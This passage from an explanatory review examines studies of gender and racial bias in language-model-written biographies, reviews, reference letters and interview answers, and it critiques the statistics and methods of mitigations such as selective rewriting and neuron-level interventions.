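Black women had the lowest share of agentic sentences of all eight groups in five of the nine sets of texts, and Hispanic women had the lowest in the other four. The contrast was largest in Llama 3's professor reviews, where 30% of the sentences about Black women were agentic, compared with 44% for White men and 47% for Asian men.

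Wan and Chang describe the combined bias as remarkably higher than the other kinds, but the combined score includes differences by both gender and race because the eight groups vary in both. If the two effects added up, with no extra penalty for being both Black and a woman, the combined scores would be about 41, 54 and 68. The actual scores are only slightly higher. Black women fare worst in many of these texts mostly because the separate disadvantages of race and gender add up.

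### Asking for no bias, or rewriting the communal sentences

The researchers first tried adding an instruction to the prompt, telling the model to display no biases in language agency across gender or race. They then tried a method they call Mitigation via Selective Rewriting:

1. The model writes the text as usual.
2. The classifier labels each sentence.
3. The model receives the text and the labels, picks out the communal phrases in the communal sentences, and suggests a more agentic replacement for each.
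4. The replacements go into the text, and the rest stays as it was.

They compared the methods on 96 prompts for each kind of text. These are the overall bias scores.

| Model and text | Original | Instruction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biographies | 65.8 | 29.9 | 33.3 |
| ChatGPT, reviews | 43.3 | 37.6 | 19.3 |
| ChatGPT, letters | 32.7 | 39.1 | 19.6 |
| Mistral, biographies | 42.4 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
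| Mistral, reviews | 32.0 | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Mistral, letters | 33.7 | 86.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 33.2 | 85.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3, reviews | 60.2 | 9.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3, letters | 44.4 | 33.6 | 13.7 |

The score was lowest after rewriting in five rows, with the instruction in two, and for the original texts in the other two. On average, the instruction raised the overall score from 43 to 48, while rewriting lowered it to 35. For gender alone, the average score was 23 for the original texts, 40 with the instruction and 15 after rewriting. Rewriting lowered the overall score for all three models' reference letters, which is the most encouraging result for recruitment.

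The instruction failed with both models. It made Mistral's reviews much more agentic for men, while ChatGPT's became slightly more agentic for women than for men. As with GPT-3's job ads, a general instruction to be fair doesn't specify what the model should write.

#### How much of this is chance

The samples were too small for most of these comparisons. For Mistral's professor reviews, the original gender score was 36.6 on all 600 prompts but 0.05 on the sample of 96. Both scores were for text that had not been rewritten, so the difference must have come from the choice of prompts or the randomness of the output.

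Some bias would appear by chance even if a model treated women and men identically. If half of its sentences were agentic and each text had ten independent sentences, the average gender score in a single run with 48 texts per gender would be about 21, close to the 23 that the original texts averaged. The evidence that rewriting reduces bias is therefore much weaker than it appears in the table, although Mistral's very high scores after the instruction are harder to explain by chance. Chance is not a concern for the main finding about gender, because the same calculation for the full benchmark gives less than 1 for biographies and letters.

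#### Why rewriting should narrow the gap

We can expect the method to work because women have more communal sentences to rewrite. In the earlier example, men have four communal sentences out of ten and women have six. If rewriting makes half of each group's communal sentences agentic, men end up with eight agentic sentences and women with seven, and the difference in their gaps falls from 40 points to 20. If every rewrite succeeds, the difference disappears because neither group has any communal sentences left.

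The method therefore doesn't have to treat women and men differently, or even identify anyone's gender. This makes it less likely to overshoot than the film-script trial, which rewrote only sentences about women. But it works only if the rewrites succeed about equally often for each group.

In Mistral's reviews, the share of agentic sentences rose by 27 percentage points for Black men but only 13 for Black women, and the combined score went up. Wan and Chang take this as a sign that minority groups need a stronger method, but the result could also be due to chance, since each group had only about 12 rewritten texts.

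### One classifier as guide and judge

The same classifier chooses the sentences to rewrite and scores the result, so this test has the same weakness as the tests of GPT-3's fine-tuned job ads and of PowerTransformer. The rewriting prompt also defines the two kinds of language in the same words as the prompt that produced the classifier's training sentences, so a model that follows it will write sentences that the classifier has learned to label agentic.

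Carmen's review shows how little may need to change. Four of its nine sentences were agentic before rewriting, and five were afterward. Her way of "making everyone feel welcome and included" became "fostering an inclusive and productive learning environment". The new wording sounds more like a performance report, but it doesn't clearly make Carmen seem more capable.

A better test would show employers the original and rewritten letters, with the candidate's gender hidden, and ask whom they would interview. Scoring the letters with a second classifier trained on sentences written by people would also help, but the paper reports neither test.

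### What happens to the facts in a letter

Rewriting can also add claims. In the original review, a student writes that Carmen goes out of her way to make sure everyone keeps up. In the rewritten version, she does so by "implementing effective teaching strategies", which the student never mentioned.

The rewriting prompt encourages this. Its example describes a lawyer, Jenny, as "always warm and helpful" to her coworkers, and the model answer replaces this with constructive contributions and great leadership in her team. A person can be warm and helpful without leading anyone, so a boss who signed the new letter might be vouching for something untrue.

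An unsupported claim can't count as an error in the benchmark, because the candidates are fictional and there are no facts to check. It would matter in a real letter, since an employer may hire someone because of it. Women's letters start with more communal sentences, so they would get more edits and probably more unsupported claims than men's.

A safer tool would flag the communal sentences and ask the writer whether the candidate had led or achieved anything relevant. If Jenny had trained three new lawyers, the writer could mention it; otherwise, the sentence about her warmth should stay.

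### Whether communal language is a fault

Selective rewriting edits in only one direction. It treats "helpful" as a problem to fix, even in a review of a professor, whose students have good reason to value help. Kindness to patients or clients is also part of a nurse's or social worker's job.

The argument for editing in this direction is that communal praise may reduce a candidate's chance of being hired. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which communal terms in recommendation letters were associated with less favorable hiring decisions. If employers undervalue communal qualities, a woman whose letter emphasizes them is at a disadvantage today, regardless of what employers should value.

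But removing the warmth from a woman's letter could hurt her too. *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) points to research suggesting that employers judge men mainly on competence but expect women to have relational and moral qualities as well. A letter that presented a woman only as a high achiever might therefore put her at a disadvantage that a man with a similar letter wouldn't face.

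A better aim would be the same mix of agentic and communal sentences for everyone, chosen to suit the job. That could mean adding leadership to Kelly's letter where the facts support it, and warmth to Joseph's. This would improve the benchmark score as much as removing communal language would, because the score depends only on the differences between groups.

### Interview answers

Kong and colleagues found similar stereotypes in job interview answers that models wrote. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude an applicant's name and pronouns, one of 60 jobs, and one of five common interview questions. They counted words in 51 categories with LIWC, a program widely used in psychology.

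Answers for men were longer and had more words about power, achievement, risk and analytical thinking. Answers for women had more polite words and more words about emotion and other people. The differences were larger in the word categories that leaned toward men, and mostly male jobs, such as carpenter, tended to show more differences.

With 51 categories, two or three would differ significantly by chance in each comparison. But chance can't easily explain why the same categories differed in the same direction across models and questions. This held even for the question about weaknesses, because the models usually answered it by describing strengths.

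Like the 2011 lists, LIWC does not record who does what, so the study is good evidence that the wording differs but weaker evidence that the answers make women sound less capable.

### Applications written for real ads

A job application responds to an ad, so gendered wording in the ad may carry over into the application. Ding, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Probing Social Bias in Labor Market Text Generation by ChatGPT* (2024) by having GPT-3.5 write an application for each of more than 33,000 LinkedIn ads.

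Their program hides one word of a text at a time and uses a language model to predict which words could fill the blank. It ranks the words on a masculine and a feminine list by probability and subtracts the average masculine rank from the average feminine one. If the masculine words rank 1 and 3 and the feminine ones 2 and 4, the score for that blank is 3 − 2 = 1, a masculine leaning. The text's score is the average over all its words, and it can be computed even if the text contains none of the listed words. Scores for a sample of ads had a correlation of 0.85 with six experts' judgments.

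The correlation between ads and applications was 0.64 for agentic and communal wording. It was highest, at 0.78, for explicitly gendered words such as "he" and "she", and lowest, at 0.45, for wording about work and family.

Ding and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT reproduces and amplifies the bias in ads. Some correlation between the language of an ad and an application is unavoidable, though, because a good application addresses what the ad asks for. If a hospital asks for a caring nurse, the applicant should mention caring.

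The claim of amplification also doesn't hold for agentic and communal wording. On average, the applications' wording was more masculine than the ads' but closer to neutral, and it varied less. The bias was stronger in the applications for explicitly gendered words and for wording about work and family. The study didn't vary the applicant's gender, so it can't show whether ChatGPT writes more agentic applications for men.

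### GPT-5's descriptions of Italian graduates

GPT-5, a newer model, suggested similar jobs for women and men but described the two groups differently. Ullasci and colleagues gave it 24 profiles of Italian graduates under 35, half of them women. Each profile stated a gender, age, field and level of experience. They ran each profile three times, and each time the model suggested one job and three adjectives, for a total of 72 job titles and 216 adjectives.

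The job titles did not differ significantly (p = 0.27), but the adjectives did (p = 0.002). These three groups of adjectives differed most clearly:

| Type of adjective | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Relational and emotional, such as "empathetic" | 27 | 11 |
| Leadership and influence, such as "persuasive" | 13 | 25 |
| Practical and reliable, such as "responsible" | 21 | 37 |

The profiles contained nothing about personality, so GPT-5 had no basis other than gender for calling women empathetic more than twice as often as men. An audit of the job titles alone would have missed this difference.

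The researchers acknowledge that repeated answers about one profile aren't independent, which makes the p-value for adjectives lower than it should be. And 72 job titles are too few to rule out a gender difference. For example, GPT-5 suggested human resources jobs five times for women and once for men.

In a second experiment, GPT-5 read 114 real job ads and described the ideal candidate for each, who had to be either female or male. It chose a man 81 times and a woman 33 times. Every ideal candidate for human resources was a woman, and every one for technical and manufacturing work was a man. The adjectives for women and men differed here too, but this is weaker evidence of bias in descriptions because the women and men had different jobs. For example, a recruiter in human resources may need to be communicative whatever their gender.

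### Changing neurons instead of sentences

Some researchers try to change gendered output from inside the model. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for neurons (the small units that make up a model's layers) that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or neutral sentences. They then asked two small models to rewrite sentences in one of these forms while switching off the neurons for the other two.

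Two human judges found that the output had the requested gender 99% and 94% of the time with the intervention, compared with 85% and 87% without it. One judge thought the output kept the meaning slightly more often with the intervention, but the other thought it did so less often, in 86% of cases instead of 93%.

The method controls words such as "he", "she" and "they", and there is no evidence that it affects agency. Its automatic test counts only gendered and neutral terms, which You and colleagues say may miss subtler bias. The test would count a change from "she is warm and likable" to "they are warm and likable" as a complete success, even though Kelly's letter would still not call her a leader.

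Hiding the candidate's gender before the model writes the letter may help more than changing the pronouns afterward. An employer could ask for a letter about "the candidate", supply the real achievements, and add the name and pronouns at the end. The model could still guess a gender from the job or the achievements, but it couldn't treat a woman and a man with the same record differently.
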